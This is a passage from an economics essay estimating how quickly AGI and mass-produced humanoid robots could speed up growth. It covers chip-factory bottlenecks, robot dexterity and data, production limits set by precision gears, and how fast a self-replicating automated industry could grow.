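Multiplying 1.4x for workers, 1.5x to 2x for firms and 1.3x for numbers gives about 3x to 4x. These are also guesses, and AI that invented much better ways of working could raise output further. But the tenfold figure requires all three factors to be near the top of their ranges, and the supply of copper, electricity and machine tools to rise about as much as the output of everything made with them.

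### What a chip factory would gain

Advanced chip factories are a hard test of this because they already employ few manual workers per unit of output. Machines carry the wafers through thousands of steps, and people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States has tried to estimate how much AGI would help, defining it as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed.

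He expects growth rates to rise by only 20 to 30% over the next two to three years. Total chip production would grow by 8.4–9.1% a year instead of 7%, and production of the most advanced chips by 16.8–18.2% instead of 14%. He doesn't think capable humanoid robots would change this much, so in his account neither cognitive nor physical labor is the main constraint.

The bottlenecks he lists are mostly machines and waiting times:

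- Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest features. Each costs about $300 million and takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and ASML's suppliers would have to expand too.
- Engineers find out why chips fail by running real wafers, and one run can take months. Getting a new process to work well has historically taken one to two years. AI could analyse each run much faster, but simulations can't yet replace the runs.
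- Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment needs weeks or months of testing to reveal slow faults.
- Construction crews can't install the equipment until they have finished the building.

He also mentions a shortage of technicians but considers it fixable, because training takes eight weeks to two years and AI could improve it.

He is 70–80% confident in this analysis of the bottlenecks. He is much less sure what AGI could do, and he calls the 20–30% growth figure a guess. The bottlenecks are real, but he doesn't calculate the figure from them. Building one of these factories also takes about two or three years, so a forecast over that period mostly covers projects that companies have already started. He would change his mind if AI helped ASML more than triple its yearly output within two years.

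The difference he expects would still be modest over a longer period. Production of advanced chips grows tenfold in about 18 years at 14% a year, and in about 14 years at 18%. The tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour looks very optimistic by comparison. But chip factories are among the most complicated and automated in the world, so a good planner would find much less slack to remove there than on a building site where crews spend half the morning waiting for materials.

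Slow chip production wouldn't keep cognitive work scarce for long, either. Trammell and Korinek cite a review which found that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has tended to halve each year. If the number of chips also grew by 18% a year, the supply of cognitive work would more than double annually.

### When GDP could take off before robots arrive

A one-time gain produces explosive growth only if it arrives quickly. For growth to average 30% a year, output has to double within 2.6 years, triple within 4.2 or rise tenfold within 8.8. Growth might still exceed 30% in a single year of a slower expansion.

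If the elasticity is about 0.5 and physical work earns half of all income, explosive growth before robots is very unlikely. Free cognitive labor, better-directed workers and some office workers moving into physical jobs might together quadruple output, but firms would have to retrain people and rebuild their operations. If this took 15 years, growth would average just under 10% a year, even before counting regulation and slow adoption. Jones (2026) reaches a similar view in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

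It becomes plausible if the elasticity stays near or above 1 over a very large increase in cognitive work. That could happen if people spent their extra income on things that need a lot of design and little physical work. A commenter on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* thinks rich people wouldn't want ten houses each, and would buy better medical devices and more elaborate hospitals, where research and coordination may limit output more than physical work does. That may be right, but people would still have to build and staff the hospitals, and the chips in the devices come from the factories just described.

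Explosive growth could also come from research that raised the productivity of physical work by 30% or more each year. This seems to me the most credible way for GDP to take off while people still do the physical work, though the same research could easily automate that work first. AI systems able to improve cranes and drills that quickly would also be working on robots, so better research would leave less time before robots took over. Trammell and Korinek also expect automated research to bring full automation closer.

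## Why capable robots may arrive later than human-level AI

Chinese manufacturers shipped about 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, but very few humanoids anywhere do a job that someone would otherwise pay a person to do. Either the AI that controls them isn't good enough or their bodies aren't, and the robotics lag depends a lot on which it is. If control is the problem, AGI might solve it quickly, and a software update would make existing machines far more useful. If the bodies are the problem, engineers have to build better ones, run them until they break and redesign them, which takes time however brilliant the engineers are.

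In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether robots' control or their bodies are the bigger problem. Cotra suspects it is control, which she also suspects caused the long delays with self-driving cars. Lee, a journalist who has covered driverless cars and delivery robots for years, had told her that good enough control within ten years wouldn't surprise him. He is more doubtful about the bodies, specifically how well their hands work, how long they last and what they cost to repair. This disagreement is one reason Cotra thinks AI will probably manage without human labour within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty.

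### Could AGI control a robot?

We can separate the two problems by putting a person at the controls and seeing what the machine can do. Binder points out that people have used remotely operated machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great cost. A human operator makes that programming unnecessary, but paying one for every machine made sense only where a person couldn't be present. If AI did the operator's job cheaply, it would be worth building such machines for ordinary work.

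1X, which makes a home robot called NEO, evidently expects a similar gap, with the robot's body able to manage more than its software. It sells NEO for $20,000 with only basic autonomy, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores.

If AGI can do every remote job, as Binder assumes, it can also control robots, because operating a machine from a distance is itself a remote job. But the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out motor skills, so a system could meet it and still be very bad at using a screwdriver.

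Today's models can know how to do a chore without being able to carry it out. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, tested its model on everyday tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics", including unlocking a door with a key, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. The model succeeded 52% of the time on average, after less than nine hours of extra training data for most tasks (*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, 2025). The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from text and images but not from robots. This second model never completed a task, and on average it got 9% of the way through, compared with 72% for the robot model.

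The ordinary model was nowhere near AGI, though, and AGI wouldn't have to move the arm itself. Much of what robotics researchers do now is computer work, and AGI could do it too. It could write simulators, sort through recordings and train a separate, faster model to control the arm.

This progress has already started. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to produce robot movements directly. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this robotics' "GPT-3 moment", after the 2020 model that first handled many language tasks without special training. Powerful coding agents arrived about five years after GPT-3. If robotics took equally long, robots would reach a similar stage around 2028, and most of the delay Lee expects would have to come from something other than the control software.

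### Scarce data and the sense of touch

AGI would need data to train a model for robot movements, and very little exists. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but there is no similar record of physical details such as how hard people squeeze a sponge. Forethought gives this as one reason to expect AI to automate physical tasks later than cognitive ones, along with the wider range of physical tasks and the practical difficulties of handling real objects. Coefficient Giving, citing Epoch AI, notes that the largest models for robot manipulation used only about 1% as much computing power in training as the largest AI models in other fields. Developers could afford much more computing power, but they don't have enough good data to use it on.

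*Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, published by Rodney Brooks in September 2025, argues that humanoid companies are also collecting the wrong kind of data. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, and that in all three cases engineers already knew how to record what mattered. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras preserved what a viewer needs, and writing did the same for language. There is not yet any comparable technology for recording, storing or playing back touch, so a model trained on videos of hands gets data about their movements but not about the forces involved.

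Human hands depend heavily on those forces. Brooks cites research that counted about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He also describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers numb her fingertips, she drops matches, fumbles to turn one the right way round and takes about four times as long.

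But she does light it, in about half a minute, though she could still feel with the rest of her hand. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still be useful, because it doesn't sleep. Working 20 hours a day, seven days a week, it would do 35 hours' worth of human work a week, nearly a full-time job. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, find that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but don't consider this the main obstacle.

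A reader of the essay offered another counterexample: Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that factory workers often have to reach into a space they can't see and find the right part by feel. She could do such jobs only if somebody reorganised them. This is a good reply to companies that promise robots will take over human jobs unchanged, but Binder expects factories to change their tools, for example by mounting a drill directly on a robot's arm so that nothing has to grip it. He also points to amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Most people who wear a hook also have a natural hand, so the comparison makes the hook look a little more capable than it is, but it still shows that a good controller can do a lot with crude hardware.

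Companies are also trying to fix the data problem. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes robots with touch sensors in their fingertips and cameras in their palms. Its *Introducing Index* describes how the company first tried to buy recordings of people doing physical tasks, found them inadequate and built an app to collect its own. *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a Kommersant column by Леви, reports that over 86,000 people take part each week and add about 35 minutes of video every second, which would be about 18 million hours a year.

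In September 2026, Figure tested the resulting model, Helix 2.5, by sending robots into 30 homes they had never seen to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere, with different toys, towels and bedding. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a human intervening for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. With a model that had the same design and practice data but hadn't learned from the Index videos, they succeeded in 9%.

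The bodies were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from better control. This strongly supports Cotra and shows that video can teach a robot more than Brooks allows. It doesn't settle the argument about touch, because a robot can see whether it is holding a towel and can fold one acceptably even if it is a centimetre or two off. Factory work often needs more precision. *X2Real* (2026), which tests robot models in simulation, reports success rates often close to zero for plugging in a charger, turning a screw and placing a ring on a rod. Simulated motors don't overheat or wear out, so these failures also suggest poor control, including a poor sense of contact.

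The Chinese battery maker CATL provides an important exception. Rivière and Denain report that its humanoids insert connectors on floppy cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. So a robot can learn delicate work if a company prepares it for one particular plug, but a maintenance technician deals with hundreds of different plugs.

### Bodies that last

Holson's tasks also show how often hardware is the obstacle. He warned in IEEE Spectrum that it would be very hard for a robot gripper to hold a knife firmly enough to scoop and spread peanut butter, yet Physical Intelligence made a peanut butter sandwich with a simple gripper. The hardware ruled out only two of the hardest tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. The robots still failed about half the time on the tasks they could physically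 do.

However, a robot body that can do a task once may not last through a year of it. Most robot hands in factories still have two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure 02 humanoid worked for about 1,250 hours, or roughly 31 weeks of a full-time human job, placing more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. The investment research firm Sacra reports that this work exposed unreliable electronics in the robot's forearms and wrists, and that Figure redesigned its next model as a result.

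Lee bases his view that people underestimate this stage on Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements at about four miles an hour. When he visited them at George Mason University six years before the debate, the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still haven't done so. He isn't sure why, but suggests a mixture of repairs, human maintenance, reliability work and thin profit margins.

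The slow spread of Starship's robots shows that a working machine can take many years to become a big business, though it isn't evidence about dexterity because the robots have no hands. But delivering sandwiches earns little, and companies would have had far more reason to hurry if the same robot had replaced scarce, well-paid workers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested technicians in chip factories as an example. Lee doubted that replacing them would make the factories run much faster.

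Walking robots also fall over. Brooks points out that a robot twice as large in every dimension is eight times as heavy, so a full-size humanoid can do far more damage than the half-size ones in many demonstrations. He advises people to stay three metres away from one while it walks. The risk of falls matters a great deal in a care home, but much less in a factory where robots roll on wheels behind a barrier.

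Cotra finds it useful to ask whether someone could build an excellent robotic hand today for $100 million. The answer would show whether engineers mostly need to bring down the cost or still have a research problem to solve. Lee grants that hands may not have to be excellent. He says large numbers of cheap, dependable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

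The sceptics and Binder disagree less than it first appears. Even Brooks expects plenty of useful robots within fifteen years, though with wheels, extra arms, simple grippers or suction cups. He rejects the idea that humanoid robots will soon do everything people do, but an industrial explosion doesn't require such robots.

### From 99% to dependable

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had software that handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years before the debate. Lee recalls that people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but he expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless.

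Figure's living-room test gives a sense of how much harder dependable work is. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, and missing one counted as failure. Suppose that it tidies a room with 14 toys successfully 56% of the time, the average for all three chores, and that its chance of success is the same for every toy. Its success rate per toy is then

0.56^(1/14) ≈ 0.96.

To tidy the whole room 99% of the time, it would need

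0.99^(1/14) ≈ 0.9993.

The robot's errors would have to fall from about one toy in 25 to one in 1,400. A smarter controller could achieve part of this reduction by noticing mistakes and trying again. If the robot went back for each missed toy and succeeded 96% of the time on the second attempt, it would complete the room about 98% of the time. But mistakes tend to repeat. For example, a toy that has rolled out of reach under the sofa will still be there on the second attempt.

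In industry, people can handle whatever the robots can't. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying boxes of parts to a robot bolted to the floor. He thinks this could keep people essential for a long time. Binder draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. If people still have to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 can take it on, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

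Lee objects that those last tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine. A steelworks with 2,000 employees could keep 100 of them for the last 5% of the work and send the others elsewhere, but a remote pumping station with one technician may still need that person. Binder's twentyfold figure is therefore too high for the economy as a whole. The objection is weaker for the large factories that would build robots, and many repair workers already travel from site to site. Robots that need some help could therefore support very fast physical growth long before AI could manage without people.

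The same distinction weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He says the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is speculative, but Lee's example matters mainly for whether AI could survive without humans. During an industrial boom, the technicians would still be at work and could show the robots what to do.

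### Where robots stood in late 2026

Robots already do a good deal of paid work without human control, mostly in places that suit them. Rivière and Denain report that thousands of driverless trucks haul material at remote mines and that warehouse robots pick varied goods with over 99% reliability. But no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC, and the best attempt at assembling IKEA furniture needed a person to drive the screws. They found that the main bottleneck was transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining.

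| Task | Conditions | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels for commercial laundries | Similar towels every day | 99% | Rivière and Denain |
| Loading parts in a bearing factory | Fixed workstations | Over 98% | City News Service |
| Household chores | Homes the robot had never seen | 56% | Infobae |
| Robot Olympics | Difficult tasks, with some training for each | 52% | Physical Intelligence |
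| Simulated tabletop tasks, one model | Similar to its training | 54% | *X2Real* |
| The same tasks and model | Different from its training | 34% | *X2Real* |

Robots from the company DYNA folded over 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months, so fairly ordinary hardware can keep doing a simple job if the software is good enough. This supports a short lag between human-level AI and capable robots.

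Results from the bearing factory are less encouraging. About a dozen humanoids there ran for 1,000 hours in a year and handled 60,000 parts. They took 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled person takes 15. At that speed, 60,000 parts take only 600 to 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours are almost certainly a total for all the robots. That is about 80 hours each, or two ordinary working weeks. The robots succeeded 98% of the time, which means each failed nearly twice per hour of work. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and oil on the floor and changing light still caused trouble. According to City News Service, humanoids are at least eight years away from car-factory jobs such as welding, painting and assembling wiring.

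Most other factory humanoids are also still in trials, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Even the newest general models need preparation for each job. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offered its latest models to other companies, which adapt them by uploading data from their own robots.

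These snapshots may go out of date quickly. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he published his challenge in September 2025, but robots had beaten much of it within months, as Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* recounts. But his tasks required only a successful demonstration, and the bearing factory shows how much work remains after that.

### How far AGI could shorten the wait

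All of these results came from AI well short of AGI, with people doing much of the research. AGI could run far more experiments in simulation, find better ways to learn from a few examples, and use computing power that robotics has not yet used. Control would probably improve fastest. Each working robot would also record forces and mistakes, providing the data that Brooks says the field lacks.

Durability would improve more slowly. To show that a robot hand lasts 10,000 hours, engineers have to run one for that long, which takes almost 14 months without a break. They can test hundreds at once and speed up wear with heat and heavy loads, but accelerated tests can miss faults that appear only in normal use. Three or four generations of a new hand could therefore take several years, even if AI designed each one in an afternoon.

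Companies could start building robots in large numbers before anyone perfects a robotic hand. Arms with simple grippers could do much of the work in new factories designed around them, and people could do the rest. Construction is harder to automate because a building site changes every day. An industry that keeps doubling would also need many new buildings. Builders could make more of each building in a factory, but robots or people would still have to lay the foundations and assemble the parts on site.

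## How quickly robots could be built in large numbers

If someone finished a capable general-purpose robot tomorrow, its software could be copied to every suitable machine within days, but very few such machines would exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, while billions of people do physical work. The paper assumes that robots become able to do most manual jobs, so demand is almost unlimited, and examines how fast factories could meet it.

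### Where production stands

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They consider four-legged robots a better guide, because customers use them for inspection and security. The cheapest four-legged models now cost about $1,600.

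Newer figures for humanoids vary widely. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body counted over 40,000 shipped from China alone in the first half of 2026, but the body did not disclose how it counted. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) gives just over 22,000 for the whole world. Counterpoint's figures are easier to compare with Epoch AI's because its total for 2025, reported in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, was also 16,000.

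Another 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, which would mean production doubled in roughly seven months. The trend has therefore nearly held, but it still depends on unusual demand. Entertainment, research and collecting training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year, while factories and warehouses accounted for 18%. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places like theme parks and shops.

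### What happened when demand jumped

To estimate what useful robots would do to these trends, Denain and Rivière looked at products that a country suddenly needed in huge numbers, mostly for war. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
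| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes rubber and drones. Rubber production started from almost nothing, and building the industry still took four years, even with government funding.

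In their scenario the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and production is doubling every nine months. (Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 amount to 64,000 a year. Doubling every nine months from there would give a little over 200,000, so the starting point still looks reasonable.) Doubling every nine months means multiplying by 2.5 each year, and the shock raises this to between

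2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 and 2.5 × 2.2 = 5.5.

After three years at those rates, production would reach between 9 and 33 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 30 million.

The top of that range requires faster growth than any case in the table, for three years in a row. If humanoid production grew as fast as American tank production, it would reach about 18 million a year. Governments at war could also order car companies to stop making cars. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks, so manufacturers would have more money to spend on fixing every shortage. The historical cases make it believable that production could grow several-fold in a year, but they don't show which part would run out first.

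### How long the factories take

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more common. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

Tesla has tried such a conversion in Fremont, California. It stopped making two car models there in spring 2026, cleared the old line in 46 days and was building production-quality Optimus humanoids by October, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Most of the equipment to make a million robots a year is in the building, but output is far lower. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, described hands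 that break and suppliers that can't keep up.

Elon Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027 (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*, 2026). To get there from 500 a week in September 2026, Tesla would have to double its output about every three months. Customers would get their first robots only in late 2027 (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026), and Tesla plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 to practise tasks and collect training data. In Fremont, at least, Tesla took less time to prepare the factory than to get the robot ready for production.

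Space and workers for final assembly shouldn't be hard to find. Agility, an American robot maker, hopes to build 10,000 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot factory. Denain and Rivière assume it will manage 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making 10 million robots a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people could build these factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. These estimates exclude the factories that make the parts.

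### The shortage of precision gears

Electric motors work best when they spin fast, but a fast motor produces little torque, or turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that lowers the speed and raises the torque. Reducing 3,000 turns a minute to 30 multiplies the torque almost a hundredfold, after a small loss to friction, so a motor small enough to fit inside a thigh can lift the whole leg.

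The gears also have to fit together very closely. If a shoulder joint has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can move by more than a millimetre without the motor turning at all. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and manufacturers use different types for different joints. For the fairly simple robot that Denain and Rivière use as their example, the limits are:

| Type of reducer | Typical use | World output per year | Needed per robot | Robots per year |
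|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other joints that carry weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The cap is therefore about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. The true limit is lower today, because this calculation assumes that all the world's reducers go to humanoids, when industrial arms and other machines need them too. The limit would fall further if most companies chose complicated hands like Tesla's, which have dozens of small actuators, because each robot might then need three times as many reducers.

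The next scarcest parts are torque sensors and the high-resolution encoders that measure joint position. Current supplies of each would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. Most other parts are plentiful. For example, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they need accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre rather than millionths, and they don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect world output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock. With a shock, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

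### How many robots by the end of 2030

Building factories and expanding reducer production both take time, so much of the first year after the shock would go into adding capacity, leaving about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière conclude that by then the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer production expands aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. The market research firm IDC (2026), which doesn't assume such a shock, forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030.

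Even in the plausible case, people would still do nearly all the physical work. If production rose smoothly from 200,000 to 7.5 million a year, the world would have built about 6 million humanoids by the end of 2030. Working day and night at a human pace, they would do the work of about 26 million full-time workers, or around 1% of the people who do physical work now. Drones, robot arms and wheeled machines would add to that. The robots would also matter more if they all went to the industries that make robots and machinery.

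The study mostly leaves out robots that build robots, and it assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything. Both assumptions make its numbers too low for a world with AGI, though leaving out robot workers may matter less at first. Final assembly of 10 million humanoids a year needs at most 120,000 workers, and companies could hire that many people, so robot workers wouldn't speed it up much. They would help more later, when mines, parts makers and construction firms all needed workers at once.

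AI engineers could be useful from the first day. For example, they might redesign joints to use gears that are easier to make and have the control software correct for the extra play. Nobody has worked out how much time this would save.

### Could car factories make a billion robots?

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a rough estimate from 2025, gets a far larger number by starting from the weight of the world's cars. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted car factories could make half as many kilograms of robot as of car, they would produce

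0.5 × 135 billion / 80 ≈ 840 million

robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years. Without converted car factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years at one doubling a year. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history.

Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A billion of Epoch AI's simple humanoids would need 1,000 to 2,000 times as many precision reducers as the world produces now. Carmakers know how to cut gears, but much of the equipment for making gears this precise doesn't exist yet. On LessWrong, a reader of *how quickly could robots scale up* pointed out that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, and Todd himself mentioned a suggestion that the batteries would take ten times the world's current lithium production.

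In the same discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that with people in charge and wartime urgency, robot production could rise tenfold every year and reach a billion in five years. Todd replied that production hadn't grown that fast even in the Second World War, and nothing in Epoch AI's table reached fivefold a year. With superintelligent AI directing everything and governments waiving the rules, Kokotajlo guessed that reaching a billion would take about one year. That would require a 100,000-fold increase in twelve months, and no historical case comes close to that.

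Todd's estimate of a billion and Epoch AI's of 10 million are closer than they look because they cover different periods. If production reached 7.5 million a year at the end of 2030 and kept growing at the same rate, it would pass a billion about four years later, seven years after the shock. In his debate with Cotra, Lee was more cautious, expecting it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots in use. His estimate includes the time needed to make them cheap and easy to repair, and the Fremont example suggests that it should.

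### Why payback time is not doubling time

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how quickly a robot would pay for itself. A robot that does a $30-an-hour job around the clock works 8,760 hours a year and produces about $263,000 worth of labour. If it costs $30,000, it pays for itself in

30,000 / 262,800 ≈ 0.11 years,

or about six weeks. Today's humanoids cost more and do less. But a $100,000 robot that worked at half a person's speed for 20 hours a day would still repay its price in 11 months.

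Repairs would add to the cost. One of Todd's readers compared a robot to a car driven 20 hours a day and estimated that upkeep might cost 220% of the purchase price every year. For a $10,000 robot, that is about $3 an hour, which is small next to a wage of $30 an hour, but the spare parts would also have to be manufactured.

Robots couldn't multiply as fast as they paid for themselves, a rate that would turn 1,000 robots into about 400,000 within a year. A robot that cleans offices earns money but doesn't make gears, so its owner can buy a second robot only if a factory has the capacity to build one. When every owner tries to do this, the price of reducers (the gearboxes in robot joints) rises long before the supply does.

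Davidson and Hadshar work through this problem in an appendix to Forethought's study, starting with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. That price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which will make robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the number of factories must double too. The new robots then have to cover the full cost of the new factories in one year instead of ten, which makes the factory's share of the price ten times as large.

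Suppose this share is $20,000. With a doubling time of one year, it rises to $200,000 and each new robot effectively costs $280,000, more than the $240,000 an existing robot earns in a year. With a doubling time of two years, it rises to only $100,000 and a new robot effectively costs $180,000, while an existing robot earns $480,000 over those two years. Earnings match the cost at a doubling time of about 13 months, well over twice the payback time.

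Building factories faster also costs more. A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean finishing factories in weeks. After both adjustments, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then lower this to about a year, because AI would do the engineering and management that might make up half the cost of a robot today. People would also help at first, and companies could switch existing factories to making robots before building new ones. But Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this estimate than on one that compares the annual output of today's factories with the value of their buildings and machines.

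## How fast a fully automated industry could copy itself

A machine-tool factory could spend a year building the equipment for a second factory like itself. Today that would waste money unless the owners could also find workers for the second factory. Once robots do the work, the owners can order more robots to staff it.

Binder uses this to explain why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. In the earlier Cobb-Douglas function, with a two-thirds weight on labour, doubling the number of machines but not workers raises output by just 26%. A second doubling adds another 26%, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles each time. Eventually replacements use up the whole investment budget, and growth stops unless inventors find ways to get more out of each worker.

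With full automation, firms can double their workers along with their machines, which doubles output. Growth then depends on how much capital (equipment, buildings and robots) it takes to make more capital. Growth might even speed up if automation restored the feedback loop between output and ideas, although Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* cautions that bottlenecks missing from the standard models could prevent this. Binder leaves out innovation and calculates how fast an economy could multiply with existing methods.

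### One industry that makes everything it needs

Imagine a single automated industry that makes all its own materials, machines and robots. Its growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/k − d

where a is the value of the inputs it uses up per dollar of output, k is the capital it needs per dollar of yearly output, and d is the fraction of that capital that wears out each year.

Suppose a fully automated industry produces $100 of goods a year with $60 of capital (k = 0.6). It uses up $50 of those goods as materials and energy (a = 0.5), which leaves $50. Replacing the 8% of its capital that wears out each year takes $4.80, and the remaining $45.20 becomes new capital. The industry therefore grows at 45.2/60, or about 0.75 a year. At that continuous rate, output doubles in 0.693/0.75 years, or about 11 months.

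These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that growth depends on capital needs and consumption. If the industry needed twice as much capital per dollar of output, it would grow at 34% a year and take two years to double. Consumption could slow it much more. If people consumed four-fifths of the $50, $10 would remain. After replacements, $5.20 would be left to add to the $60 of capital, so capital would grow by about 9% a year and output would take eight years to double.

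### Extending the formula to 400 industries

The mix of industries also matters, because only some of what a real economy produces can be used to build factories. Suppose an economy has only steel mills and machine factories, and nothing wears out. A mill needs $1 of machines for every $1 of steel it makes in a year. A machine factory needs 50 cents of machines for every $1 of machines it makes in a year, and it uses up 50 cents of steel making them.

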